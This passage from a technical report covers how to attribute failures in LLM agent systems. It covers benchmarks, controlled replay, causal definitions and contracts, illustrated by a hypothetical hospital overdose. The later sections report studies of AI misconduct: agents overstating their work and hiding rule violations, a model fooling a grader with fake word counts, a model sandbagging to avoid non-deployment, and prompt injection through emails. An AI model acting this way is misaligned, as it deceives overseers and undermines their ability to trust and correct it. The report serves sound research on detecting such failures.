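|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 12.7% | 0.0% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 78.6% |
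| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 82.1% |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave the right answer more often than the best probe on any of the small models. Zheng and colleagues conclude that making models bigger isn't enough to solve the problem, and size did make little difference among the small models. But the gap between the small models and the commercial ones suggests that a more capable model helps a good deal.

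These scores aren't directly comparable with DeFA's. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short and 28 long logs, about half of Who&When. With only 28 long logs, one answer changes the score on them by 3.6 points. Across both kinds of log, GPT-5.6 Terra was right in about 47% of cases, which is close enough to DeFA's 52.7% to make DeFA worth testing with one of these models.

### Coding agents

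Logs from coding agents are long and consist mostly of tool output. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) built RootSE, a dataset of logs from 102 failed runs by four agents that were repairing or extending real software. The runs have about 52 steps each, and tool output, such as file listings and source code, makes up three quarters of the text.

They began with 500 runs and removed those with unclear tasks or unfair tests, which left 364. They then kept only the 102 runs that failed exactly one test, because several failed tests might have had several causes. The failures in these runs are probably easier to attribute than average, and a run like Thursday's, in which several parts were at fault, might have been excluded.

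In 41% of the failures, the agent went wrong while looking for the code it had to change, in 42% while writing the change, and in 11% while checking it. The rest came from errors in using tools or running commands.

The paper's own method, also called TrajAudit, starts from the failed test and uses a language model to identify which phase of the work most likely went wrong. It then hides every tool output that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "error" or "exception". The model reads the shortened log and can reopen anything hidden. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no reference solution, the method found the right step in 52.0% of failures, compared with 30.4% for the best of five other methods. It used 138,000 tokens per failure, less than half as many as the step-by-step method.

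With other language models, TrajAudit's step accuracy ranged from 40.2% to 55.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at finding the step, but its explanation of the failure matched the experts' in 45.9% of cases, compared with 52.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An engineer fixing the failure needs the explanation as well as the step number.

The three original methods now have results on four datasets, and their order keeps changing:

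| Data | Model | Whole log | Step by step | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, tested in 2025 | GPT-4o | 8.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Who&When, tested in 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 27.2% | 31.5% |
| Complete traces of Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 28.1% | 16.7% | 12.9% |
| RootSE | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5% | 22.6% | 11.8% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | GLM-5.2 | 69.7% | 69.0% | 64.3% |

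Binary search is best on one dataset and worst on three, which the definition of the failure step may partly explain. The step-by-step method stops at the first mistake it notices. This suits labels that name the earliest mistake, but Chen and colleagues' labels can lie much later in the run. Their own explanation is that the traces are too long for the step-by-step method. This fits RootSE better, because RootSE uses the 2025 definition and the method still has no advantage there. A ranking from one dataset is weak evidence of how the methods would perform on the hospital's logs.

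### How far to trust the labels

All of these scores measure agreement with a label, and some labels are doubtful. Chen and colleagues considered at least 21% of Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably from the logs. *DoVer* (2025) reports a separate re-examination of the labels and also finds them uncertain. For example, when a log contains several attempts with different strategies, more than one step can be a defensible answer. Some of the models' apparent weakness also came from the prompt, which left out the guidance that the annotators had followed. Adding that guidance made the models more accurate.

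The disagreement between annotators gives a rough idea of the highest meaningful score, because even an expert can't be expected to match labels that other experts would dispute. On RootSE, two experts labelled every failure independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, which is small when there are 50 steps to choose from, so the experts picked the same step in nearly 80% of cases. A program as good as one of them would match the other's labels about that often.

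On RootSE, where the experts' agreement was 0.78, a perfect imitation of an expert would score between 78% and 88%. The lower figure is how often it would agree with another expert. It would do a little better against the final labels, which the experts settled by discussion. If each expert matches the final label with probability m, and their mistakes are independent and rarely coincide, two experts agree with probability of about m². Setting m² = 0.78 gives m = 0.88. The same calculation for Chen and colleagues' traces, where the agreement on steps was 0.64, gives 64% to 80%.

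Who&When has no such figure, but if 21% of its failures are impossible to attribute and a method gets half of those right by luck, its accuracy is limited to about 89%. The best current scores on Who&When and RootSE, between 50% and 56%, are well below these limits, so bad labels can't account for most of the errors. Huo and colleagues therefore have reason to call even the best models' accuracy modest. A future score of 95% on Who&When would suggest that the method had learned the annotators' habits.

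Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that a failure often has several valid causes, and that models only seem bad at attribution because benchmarks accept a single answer. For their dataset, MP-Bench, three experts each read 289 logs and marked every step that they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. So when one expert marked a step, each of the other two had also marked it only about 48% of the time on average.

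That is far less agreement than on RootSE, but the experts had a different task. On RootSE, they shared a written guideline and had to choose one step. On MP-Bench, they could mark as many steps as they liked, and the researchers deliberately didn't tell them what a correct run should look like. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The high agreement on RootSE may partly reflect a shared convention about what to call the cause. However, RootSE's annotators also corrected the chosen step in 30 of the runs and let the agent continue, and all 30 then succeeded, so those labels don't rest on convention alone.

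### Would accepting several causes change the ranking?

MP-Bench scores a model by how closely its ranking of the steps matches the experts' votes, with 1 for a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long logs and 0.79 on the short ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. These results show that models often find steps that experts consider important. In and colleagues conclude that earlier claims about the weakness of language models came from the design of the benchmarks. But ranking steps for partial credit is much easier than naming one exact step, so the higher scores don't show that the earlier ones were wrong.

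The experiment can't show whether the ranking of methods would change, because all six models used the same method, which was to read the whole log at once. Step by step and binary search each return a single step, so they would need changes before they could be used in this experiment.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the ranking of the methods depends on how strict the scoring is. On Who&When with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeFA identifies the exact step in 48.9% of cases and the whole-log method in only 14.7%. If an answer within three steps of the label counts as correct, DeFA scores 69.0% and the whole-log method 72.8%. Most of the logs have at most ten steps, so a window of three steps on either side can cover most of a log, and this test is too lenient to show which method is better. But the whole-log score already rises to 46.2% with a tolerance of one step, so the model may often find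 the right place and miscount the steps.

A short list would be more useful to the hospital than a single name anyway. A study by In and colleagues found that pooling one answer each from several different models gave better rankings than pooling three answers from the same model. The hospital could give Thursday's trace to models from different companies and have the safety officer check every step that any model identifies, starting with the ones they agree on. It should also tell the models that the laboratory feed and the pharmacist are possible answers.

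## Attributing a failure by changing a step and running again

When a language model reads Thursday's trace and attributes the failure to the dosing agent, its answer is a guess that the order would have been correct if that agent had acted differently. The hospital can test the guess by replay. It restores the system to its state just before the dosing agent accepted Monday's kidney value, replaces that step with a corrected one, such as a request for a new value, and lets the agents continue. Nobody corrects the later steps, although Zhang and colleagues' definition of a decisive error assumes that someone does. Correcting a harmless early slip therefore won't prevent the failure unless the agents happen to avoid the mistake that caused it.

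### Comparing with an unchanged run

The agents might avoid the failure on a rerun even without a correction, because language models' outputs vary from run to run. Suppose that rerunning from the same step with the original action succeeds 30% of the time. A useless correction would then also succeed 30% of the time. A correction that works 90% of the time is only three times as likely to succeed, so a single success is weak evidence that the correction helped.

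The hospital therefore needs a control, a set of replays from the same step with the original action left in place. The effect of the correction is

effect = success rate after the correction − success rate with the original action

Suppose the hospital runs 20 replays of each kind, and the dose is right in 16 of the corrected runs (80%) and 6 of the unchanged ones (30%). The effect is 50 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/20 + 0.3 × 0.7/20), or about 0.14, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 23 to 77 points. The correction almost certainly helps, but the size of its effect is still uncertain. With 80 replays of each kind and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 37 to 63 points.

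The control, an unchanged replay, has to start from the same step as the corrected run. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, studied 62 failures in a simulated online shop, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Unchanged replays from a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time. Those from the first irreversible action succeeded 3.5% of the time, partly because the researchers had kept only failures that rarely went away when rerun from there.

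In one of these failures, an agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Unchanged replays from that step succeeded once in five tries, while replays with the corrected email succeeded five times out of five for most models. This contrast could still be due to chance. If the correction had no effect, six successes would split five to one between the two groups about 5% of the time. Another model changed a refund at step 42. None of its five runs succeeded, while three of the unchanged runs from that step did. Without the unchanged runs, the change would have seemed only unhelpful, when it may have done harm.

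### How many guesses survive

*DoVer* tests guesses that a language model makes from the log. It divides a run into attempts, each with a plan and the steps that carry it out, and the model proposes a faulty step in each. It then rewrites the plan or an instruction from the orchestrator, restores the saved state, and runs the system three times with the change.

A guess counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents carried out the change at least twice, the guess is partly validated if they got measurably further with the task and refuted if they didn't. All other cases are inconclusive, often because the agents didn't follow the new instruction.

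| Tasks | Guesses tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 234 | 49 | 16 | 46 | 123 |

About a fifth of the guesses held up when tested, and more than half remained undecided. Some of the undecided cases had a different fault. In one, the new instruction told the web-browsing agent to jump to the end of a page, but the agent had no tool to do this. After the researchers added one and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three previously undecided cases.

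DoVer may have validated too many guesses, because it compares its three runs with the original failure and not with unchanged replays. If unchanged replays succeed 28% of the time, a useless edit will pass the two-out-of-three rule 19% of the time. Chance would then validate about 44 of the 234 guesses, nearly as many as the 49 that passed. Canale and Soulis cite another collection of failures in which unguided reruns succeeded only 6.9% of the time, a rate at which chance would validate about three. The lower rate is probably closer for the Who&When tasks, where only 17.6% of runs succeeded even after an edit. Some newer systems include a control. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), one called AED retries the original action where the agent's software allows it.

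Chen and colleagues used replay to choose among steps that might have caused a failure. A model selected up to three suspicious steps from the complete trace and worked out what each should have produced. The software then altered the input at each of those steps and replayed the next three steps. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, about seven more correct answers among 220 failures, and agent accuracy barely changed. The researchers stopped after three steps because many failures came from the design of the whole system, so even a good correction might not rescue the run. The test therefore measures whether behaviour improves over the next few steps, which is weaker evidence of a cause than a changed outcome.

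### Labels made by replay

Replay can also produce labels for training attribution models. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built a dataset of more than 2,000 labelled failures this way. For each failed run, a language model proposes a correction to the first step, and the software simulates the rest of the run. If the run still fails, the model moves on to the next step. The first step whose correction leads to success becomes the label.

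The published procedure runs each correction once and has no control, which biases it towards attributing the failure to early steps. Suppose the mistake is at step 9 and correcting the earlier steps does not help. If a rerun succeeds by chance 7% of the time, the search has a 44% chance of stopping before step 9. If a rerun succeeds by chance 28% of the time, the search has a 93% chance of stopping too early. The model that writes the corrections also sees the right answer to the task. The researchers tell it not to reveal the complete solution, but even a hint could make a rerun succeed from a step where nothing was wrong.

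The examples that AgenTracer creates by injecting faults into successful runs also need a control, which is a rerun without the fault. If 20% of these control reruns fail, about a fifth of harmless changes will appear to have caused a failure.

### Scoring a correction by its effect

ReplayRCA compares every correction with five unchanged replays. Each of 13 language models read the 62 failed runs and, for each run, chose one step and one replacement action. The software discarded or shortened free text in the replacement so that the model couldn't use it to give the agent instructions. Average effects ranged from 32 to 51 percentage points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them.

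Canale and Soulis also scored each model by how often it chose the step that most of the others considered decisive. This turned out to be a different skill from repairing the run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first on that measure but eighth on repairs. A repair also need not identify where the failure began. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step can rescue the run.

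The results come from one simulated shop, and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. The researchers kept only failures that an agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts. When they looked for such failures in a stronger agent, they found three in 210 first attempts, and unchanged replays of those three succeeded 60% to 80% of the time.

This makes the method less useful for a very reliable system. If the hospital's agents get a dose wrong at random in 1% of runs, an unchanged replay will usually succeed, and no correction can raise the success rate by more than about one percentage point. Replay with a control is good at finding a fault that repeatedly produces the same failure, but it is little help in explaining a mistake that rarely recurs.

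### Redrawing a step without correcting it

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a different kind of replay, which suits mistakes that happen by chance. The software keeps every step before the suspected one and has the same agent decide that step again, without anyone writing a correction. It repeats this many times to measure how often the run still fails.

Redrawing a harmless early step can also prevent the failure, because it gives the agent another chance to avoid the real mistake later. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which redrawing still clearly lowers the failure rate. Suppose the dosing agent usually notices at step 3 that a kidney value is old, but happened to miss it on Thursday. Redrawing step 1, 2 or 3 would often lead to the right dose, but redrawing step 4 would not, so the method picks step 3.

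If the agent never checks dates, resampling step 3 won't change the outcome, and the method will miss the fault. The hospital could start by rerunning the task without changing any step. If the reruns usually succeed, it should look for the step where the agent made a bad choice by chance, and if they usually fail, it should test corrections. Shah has checked the method only on small artificial examples with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

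### Does the restored run match the original?

Changing a step and running again assumes that the restored state behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this assumption in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using 24 saved states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

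The snapshot had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched. Comparing restored copies only with each other would have missed the error. The error didn't change the final result in any case, and a fixed program, not a language model, chose the actions, so the experiment doesn't show how often such errors lead to a wrong attribution.

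Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured rate of agreement in DoVer or the other replay methods they reviewed. Exact agreement may be impossible when the model runs on a supplier's computers. The hospital would then have to check that restored runs succeed about as often as live ones.

Changing what an agent sees can also leave earlier damage in place. If the ordering agent has already saved a wrong order, correcting the dose in its messages won't remove that order from the database. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the hospital has to restore the state from before the order was saved.

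### The cost of replay

DoVer tested about three changes per failure and ran each one three times, so each failure took roughly ten reruns. Extending a second agent framework to save and restore runs took about a thousand lines of code and a few days of one engineer's time.

Testing every step would take far more computation. The failed runs in ReplayRCA had 66 steps on average. Five corrected and five unchanged replays from each step would make 660 replays, or about as much computation as 330 complete runs, since an average replay covers half the run. If a model first reads the log and shortlists three steps, 30 replays are enough. Reading the log is therefore useful even when the model's first answer is often wrong. The amount of computation also depends on the agent. Canale and Soulis used small models because continuing the runs with a leading model would have taken 10 to 100 times as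 much computation per correction.

### When two faults are each enough

Testing whether the run would have succeeded without a fault is misleading when two faults are each enough to cause the failure. Suppose that on another order the feed delivers an outdated kidney value and the record agent reads a weight that is too high, and that either mistake alone leads to an overdose. Correcting only one of them doesn't prevent the overdose, so by this test neither fault caused it. DoVer's rules could mark both guesses as refuted, although both were right.

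By contrast, leaving the pharmacist aside, the overdose in Thursday's order happened only because the feed supplied an old value and the dosing agent didn't check its date.

| | Thursday's order: both faults needed | The other order: each fault enough |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one fault, either one | Right dose | Overdose |
| Correct both faults | Right dose | Right dose |
| Causes by the simple test | Both | Neither |
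| Causes by Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition | Both | Both |
| Shapley values | ½ each | ½ each |

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation that handles such cases. Roughly, a fault is a cause if the outcome would depend on it once certain other circumstances are changed. If the record agent had read the weight correctly, the dose would have been right with a current kidney value and an overdose with the outdated one, so the outdated value is a cause. By the same reasoning, the wrong weight is also a cause. The definition restricts which circumstances one may change, since otherwise almost anything could count as a cause. In a version Halpern published in 2015, the two faults together are the cause and each is part of it.

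Halpern and Pearl's definition also distinguishes a fault that caused the harm from one that would have caused it if the first had not occurred. Suppose the dosing agent accepts an old kidney value and an overdose follows. Had it rejected the value, a badly designed fallback would have assumed healthy kidneys and produced an overdose anyway. The simple test therefore doesn't count accepting the value as a cause. The definition lets the investigator hold fixed the fact that the fallback never ran. Without the old value there would then have been no overdose, so accepting it was a cause and the unused fallback was not.

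Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide a result among the parts that contributed to it. The calculation introduces the faults one at a time, in every possible sequence, and gives each fault its average contribution. For the second order, whichever fault is introduced first causes the overdose, and the other adds nothing. Each fault comes first in one of the two sequences, so each gets a value of one half.

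On Thursday's order, the second fault to arrive completes the failure, and each fault again gets half. Shah tested this kind of case in an artificial run that failed only if two steps both went wrong. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45, with about zero for a third, irrelevant step. The three shares add up to about 0.91 instead of 1 because the run would have failed 9% of the time even if the agent had decided every step again.

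Equal shares can therefore require different repairs. On Thursday's order, the hospital could have prevented the overdose by fixing either fault, but on the other order it would have had to fix both. To plan a repair, the hospital should test combinations of corrections and look for the smallest set that works. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which may explain the 5 of their 62 failures that no model could repair with a single action.

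Halpern and Pearl's definition is more useful for listing everything that actually contributed to one overdose. Shapley values are more useful for dividing something, such as a repair budget or the cost of a failure between two suppliers, because the shares add up to the whole. In the fallback example, a fallback that never ran would get a half share, which would be a good reason to repair it but an odd basis for charging its supplier for this overdose. A half share doesn't mean half the blame, because neither method accounts for who had a duty to prevent the failure.

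### What the hospital cannot rerun

A hospital can replay Thursday's order in a test system that can't reach the ward, so no patient is put at risk. This works because the failure was the order itself, and a pharmacist can check the dose without giving the drug. Rerunning the agents can't show whether the overdose caused a later illness.

Trading is harder to replay because other traders respond to what an agent does. If an agent sold a million shares and the price fell, the recorded prices include the market's reaction to that sale. Replaying a smaller sale against the same prices would give the wrong answer, so the firm needs a model of how other traders would have reacted to the smaller sale. A carmaker has the same problem if its car brakes earlier in the replay, because the driver behind would have reacted differently.

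The result then depends on the simulator. A simulated pharmacist who approves every order will make the dosing agent's mistakes look more damaging than they are, and one who catches every error will hide them. A simulator should at least reproduce the original failure when nothing has changed, and predict the results of cases that weren't used to build it. A simulator that passes both checks can still be wrong about what would have followed from an action nobody took.

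Someone also has to decide what the corrected step would have been. The dosing agent could have requested a new blood test, calculated a dose and attached a warning, or refused to continue. The blood test might prevent the overdose every time, while the warning would work only if the pharmacist read it. The measured effect therefore applies only to the correction tested, and a small effect may mean only that the hospital chose a poor correction.

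Trying several corrections until one works can make a useless correction look effective. If unchanged replays succeed 30% of the time, five useless corrections have about a 70% chance of producing at least one that succeeds in two or more of its three replays. The hospital should therefore decide what the dosing agent ought to have done before it runs the replays. If it tries other corrections as well, it should retest the best one with new replays and a new control.

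## Components that check and report their own faults

Before a replay, someone has to decide what the dosing agent should have done. If the hospital writes this down when it builds the system, software can check every order against it. A failed check then shows which part broke its obligations, and no one has to reconstruct those obligations from the trace.

### Contracts between components

A software contract states what a component requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its result. *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions* (Findler and Felleisen, 2002) gives the example of a function that requires a whole number greater than 9 and guarantees a whole number from 0 to 99. Software checks the input when another part of the program calls the function, and checks the result when the function returns. If the input is 5, the caller is at fault, and if the input is 12 but the result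 is 150, the function is at fault.

Assigning fault is harder when a function takes another function as input, because no check can establish in advance how the input function will behave. Findler and Felleisen delay the check until the program uses that function, and they track where the contract came from. The fault lies with whichever party supplied the bad value, even if the violation appears much later and somewhere else.

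The blamed component may not contain the bug. *Does Blame Shifting Work?* (Lazarek, King and colleagues, 2020) concluded that blame "mostly" leads programmers to the bug.

For the hospital, one requirement and one guarantee per agent might look like this:

| Agent | Requires | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Record agent | The patient number exists | Every value it passes on comes from that patient's record |
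| Dosing agent | The kidney value is less than 24 hours old | The dose follows the approved formula |
| Ordering agent | The dose has a number and a unit | The order contains the same dose |

On Thursday, the dosing agent's requirement fails as soon as the feed delivers Monday's value. The fault lies with the feed because it supplied the value, and the software can stop the run before the dosing agent calculates anything.

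Suppose the kidney value is fresh, but the weight in the patient's record is a year old and the patient has since lost 20 kilograms. The weight comes from the right record, the dose follows the formula, and the order contains the same dose. All six checks pass and the patient gets too much of the drug, because the hospital wrote a condition for the age of the kidney value but not for the age of the weight. Findler and Felleisen note that contracts generally check only certain aspects of what a function does.

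The wording of a contract also affects who is at fault. If the dosing agent guaranteed that it would use only fresh values, instead of requiring that it be given them, the same event on Thursday would be the dosing agent's fault. The contract applies the division of responsibility that the hospital chose, and it can't show whether that choice was sensible.

### Contracts on language-model agents

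*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies this idea to agents that use tools, through a system called ContrAgent. Its contracts can cover the order of actions as well as single values. In one example, an agent must have approval before it issues a refund, and the refund may not exceed $42. If the agent has approval but proposes $50, ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves. It then reports the contract, the action, and whether the agent broke its guarantee or its environment failed to meet an assumption. The agent gets a short explanation and can try again.

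Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in seven fields, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The written procedures permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
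| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker Gemini model, putting the procedures in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while contracts still blocked 98%. The contract checks compare values and count actions, so they don't depend on how capable the agent is.

This test favours contracts because the researchers built them from the benchmark's own procedures and so didn't have to work out which conditions mattered. The results measure how well contracts prevent violations, not how often the reports correctly identify the party at fault. Two of the three researchers are also affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

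Another of their tests used recorded runs by 22 models in which attackers had hidden instructions in emails and other material that the agents read. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks would have reduced the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that would still have succeeded, the agent made no malicious tool call, so the contracts had nothing to block. In the rest, it made a harmful call using values that looked legitimate.

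Existing agent software often fails to enforce the conditions it needs. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 496 places in 40 open-source systems where a program calls a language model and acts on its reply. For each place, one AI agent worked out the necessary conditions from a description of the job, without seeing the code, and another extracted the conditions the code enforced. Human reviewers checked the results.

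At 82% of these places, the program ran checks both before and after the call. But the programs did not fully meet 63% of the necessary conditions, and only 5.3% of the places met all of theirs. STORM, a research program, prompts a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and to answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it approves the topic if the model replies "no" in lower case or refuses to answer.

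Weng and colleagues also found that 67% of the conditions applied at the prompt stage were only requests to the model, with no code to enforce them. An instruction telling the dosing agent to check dates would be such a request. They triggered 38 weaknesses when testing for harmful consequences, and enforcing the missing condition in code stopped all of them. This suggests that finding the missing condition is often harder than adding it.

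### Vehicle subsystems that give reasons

Writing a condition for what a camera should see is much harder than writing one for the age of a blood test. *Explaining Errors in Complex Systems* (Gilpin, 2021) proposes that each part of a self-driving car give reasons for its output. Each subsystem translates its output into simple statements, such as "the object is large" or "the object is moving". A local monitor checks whether the statements are plausible and outputs the reasons for its verdict. A synthesizer then compares the reasons from different subsystems and resolves conflicts using an ordered list of goals, with passenger safety first and comfort and efficiency lower down.

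Gilpin applied this to the collision of March 2018 in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The monitors produced these judgements:

| Subsystem | Monitor's judgement | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Unreasonable, because the labels for what it sees are inconsistent | Discount this output |
| Lidar, which measures distances with laser light | Reasonable, with a large moving object ahead | Avoid the object |
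| Tactics, which considers the car's recent motion | Reasonable, with the car moving forward fast and consistently | Proceed |

The synthesizer has to choose between avoiding the object and proceeding. It uses the lidar's output because the reasons supporting it are strong, and disregards the vision system's because its labels are inconsistent. It also factors in that the car is going too fast to stop suddenly, and concludes that the car should veer and slow down. Its explanation also identifies the vision system as unreliable, so an engineer would know where to start looking.

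Gilpin reconstructed the Tempe accident in simulation, already knowing how the drive had ended. Her example shows how the parts could settle a disagreement, but one case can't show how often the method would find the faulty part or make a car swerve unnecessarily. She acknowledges that error detection is hard to evaluate, and lists further tests, such as scrambling the labels in existing driving data.

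Her rules can also omit something important. Under one rule, an object is a threat only if it is moving, near the car and large, so a person standing still in the road is not a threat. A monitor that looks for inconsistent labels may also miss an error if the vision system gives the same wrong label every time.

In *Accountability Layers* (2023), Gilpin distinguishes the explanations that subsystems give one another from the explanation that the whole system gives its user. The hospital could use both. Suppose the feed had put Thursday's date on Monday's kidney value, which would satisfy the contract on dates. A synthesizer might still detect a conflict between the normal kidney value and a nurse's note that the patient has passed hardly any urine since Wednesday. The pharmacist would then need only a sentence explaining the conflict. This works only if the nurse's note reaches the system.

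### Training a model to confess

A language model can also report on its own conduct in ordinary words, without a list of conditions written in advance. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions and constraints that the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it did, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements.

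During training, a separate model rewards the confession only for honesty. This reward doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats on a task can keep the reward it got by cheating and get more by admitting it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty will usually be the easiest way to earn the second reward. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the program that grades it, cheating has the higher expected reward. A false denial might also succeed half the time, but a model that admits cheating can point to exactly what it did. If the model judging the confession accepts such admissions more than half the time, admitting the cheating has a higher expected reward than denying it.

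In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the average chance that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess was 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unreported would be higher. For example, if the model broke an instruction in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. The announcement gives no comparable average for false confessions.

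According to OpenAI, almost all missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its mistake. The method is therefore weaker for unintended errors, such as overlooking the date of a kidney test result, than for deliberate shortcuts.

#### Effects on behaviour

Training a model to confess doesn't necessarily make it behave better. In one experiment, OpenAI trained a model to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, using a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, which fooled the grader. As training went on, the grader missed more of the wrong counts in the answers, but the model admitted them in nearly 100% of its confessions. OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

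Confession training could still have side effects on the main answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that it changes the same weights (the numbers learned in training) that the model uses for its normal work. It proposes putting the reporter in an add-on that developers switch off while the main model works, so that training the reporter can't change the main model's behaviour. This doesn't by itself make the reports more accurate.

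Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to admit that it had failed a specific objective. The exception was a test in which the model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to do badly. In that test, full admissions seemed to become less common after training. In most of these cases the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it was trying to stay below the limit, so an investigator would not learn from the confession why it had failed.

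#### False confessions

When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, and in most confessions it correctly said it had behaved well or didn't mention the misconduct in question. But other models may confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about four traits, including inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to these traits in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

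Some of Llama's admissions may be true, since a model can invent citations without special training. But the models still differ, so the hospital can't apply a false-confession rate measured on one model to another.

### What agents leave out of their reports

As far as their users know, most agents have had no confession training, and they finish a job with an ordinary summary. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of 339 unfaithful claims overstated how well the task had gone.

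Agents sometimes fail to report breaking a rule even when they have seen it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on simulated office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule in an internal document. When the software kept telling them to finish the job, the agents broke the rule in 43.6% of runs. In 98.3% of these violations, the rule had appeared in a tool's output before the agent first used one of its work tools. In a sample examined more closely, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it in 89% of cases. The agents' final reports still often didn't disclose the violation.

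Whether a model reports a fault can depend heavily on how it is asked. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol invented logs in which one database query returned results and a broader query never did. When he asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, the model said yes for all 110 logs. He then used 100 of them to test ordinary reporting, with a user question that only the missing data could answer. The model didn't mention the gap in 73% of its answers.

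Rocchia also asked the model to add a form with a section for unresolved matters. In 70% of the forms, the model wrote that nothing was unresolved. It reported the missing data in the form only when it had also mentioned the gap in its answer, so the form revealed nothing that a reader of the answer would have missed. The study covers one model, at a low reasoning setting, and Rocchia designed the form himself. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a completed checklist as independent evidence.

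A direct question seems to work better, provided the hospital knows what to ask. It could ask the dosing agent whether the kidney value was more than 24 hours old, but a hospital that knows to ask this could write a contract instead. Broader questions, such as whether any tool returned incomplete or outdated data, are more useful because they may also reveal faults that nobody wrote a condition for. The hospital should also ask the agent the same questions about orders with no missing data, since an agent that always answers yes would appear to find every fault.

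### Noticing a problem without correcting it

An agent may detect a problem and still act as if it hadn't. When Rocchia added the sentence "Be honest in your response.", only 9% of answers failed to mention that data was missing, but 83% mentioned it and still relied on the old data. Similarly, the hospital's dosing agent could add a note that the kidney value is old and still order the same overdose.

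If the dosing agent wrongly assumes that Monday's value is current, rereading its own reasoning may not help. Every later step of the calculation is consistent with that assumption, so rechecking the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. A message from outside that the value is three days old gives the agent new information, though it may still not act on it. In ContrAgent's healthcare tasks, the share of permitted tasks completed fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't retry after the software blocked its action, even though it was told why and was allowed to try again.

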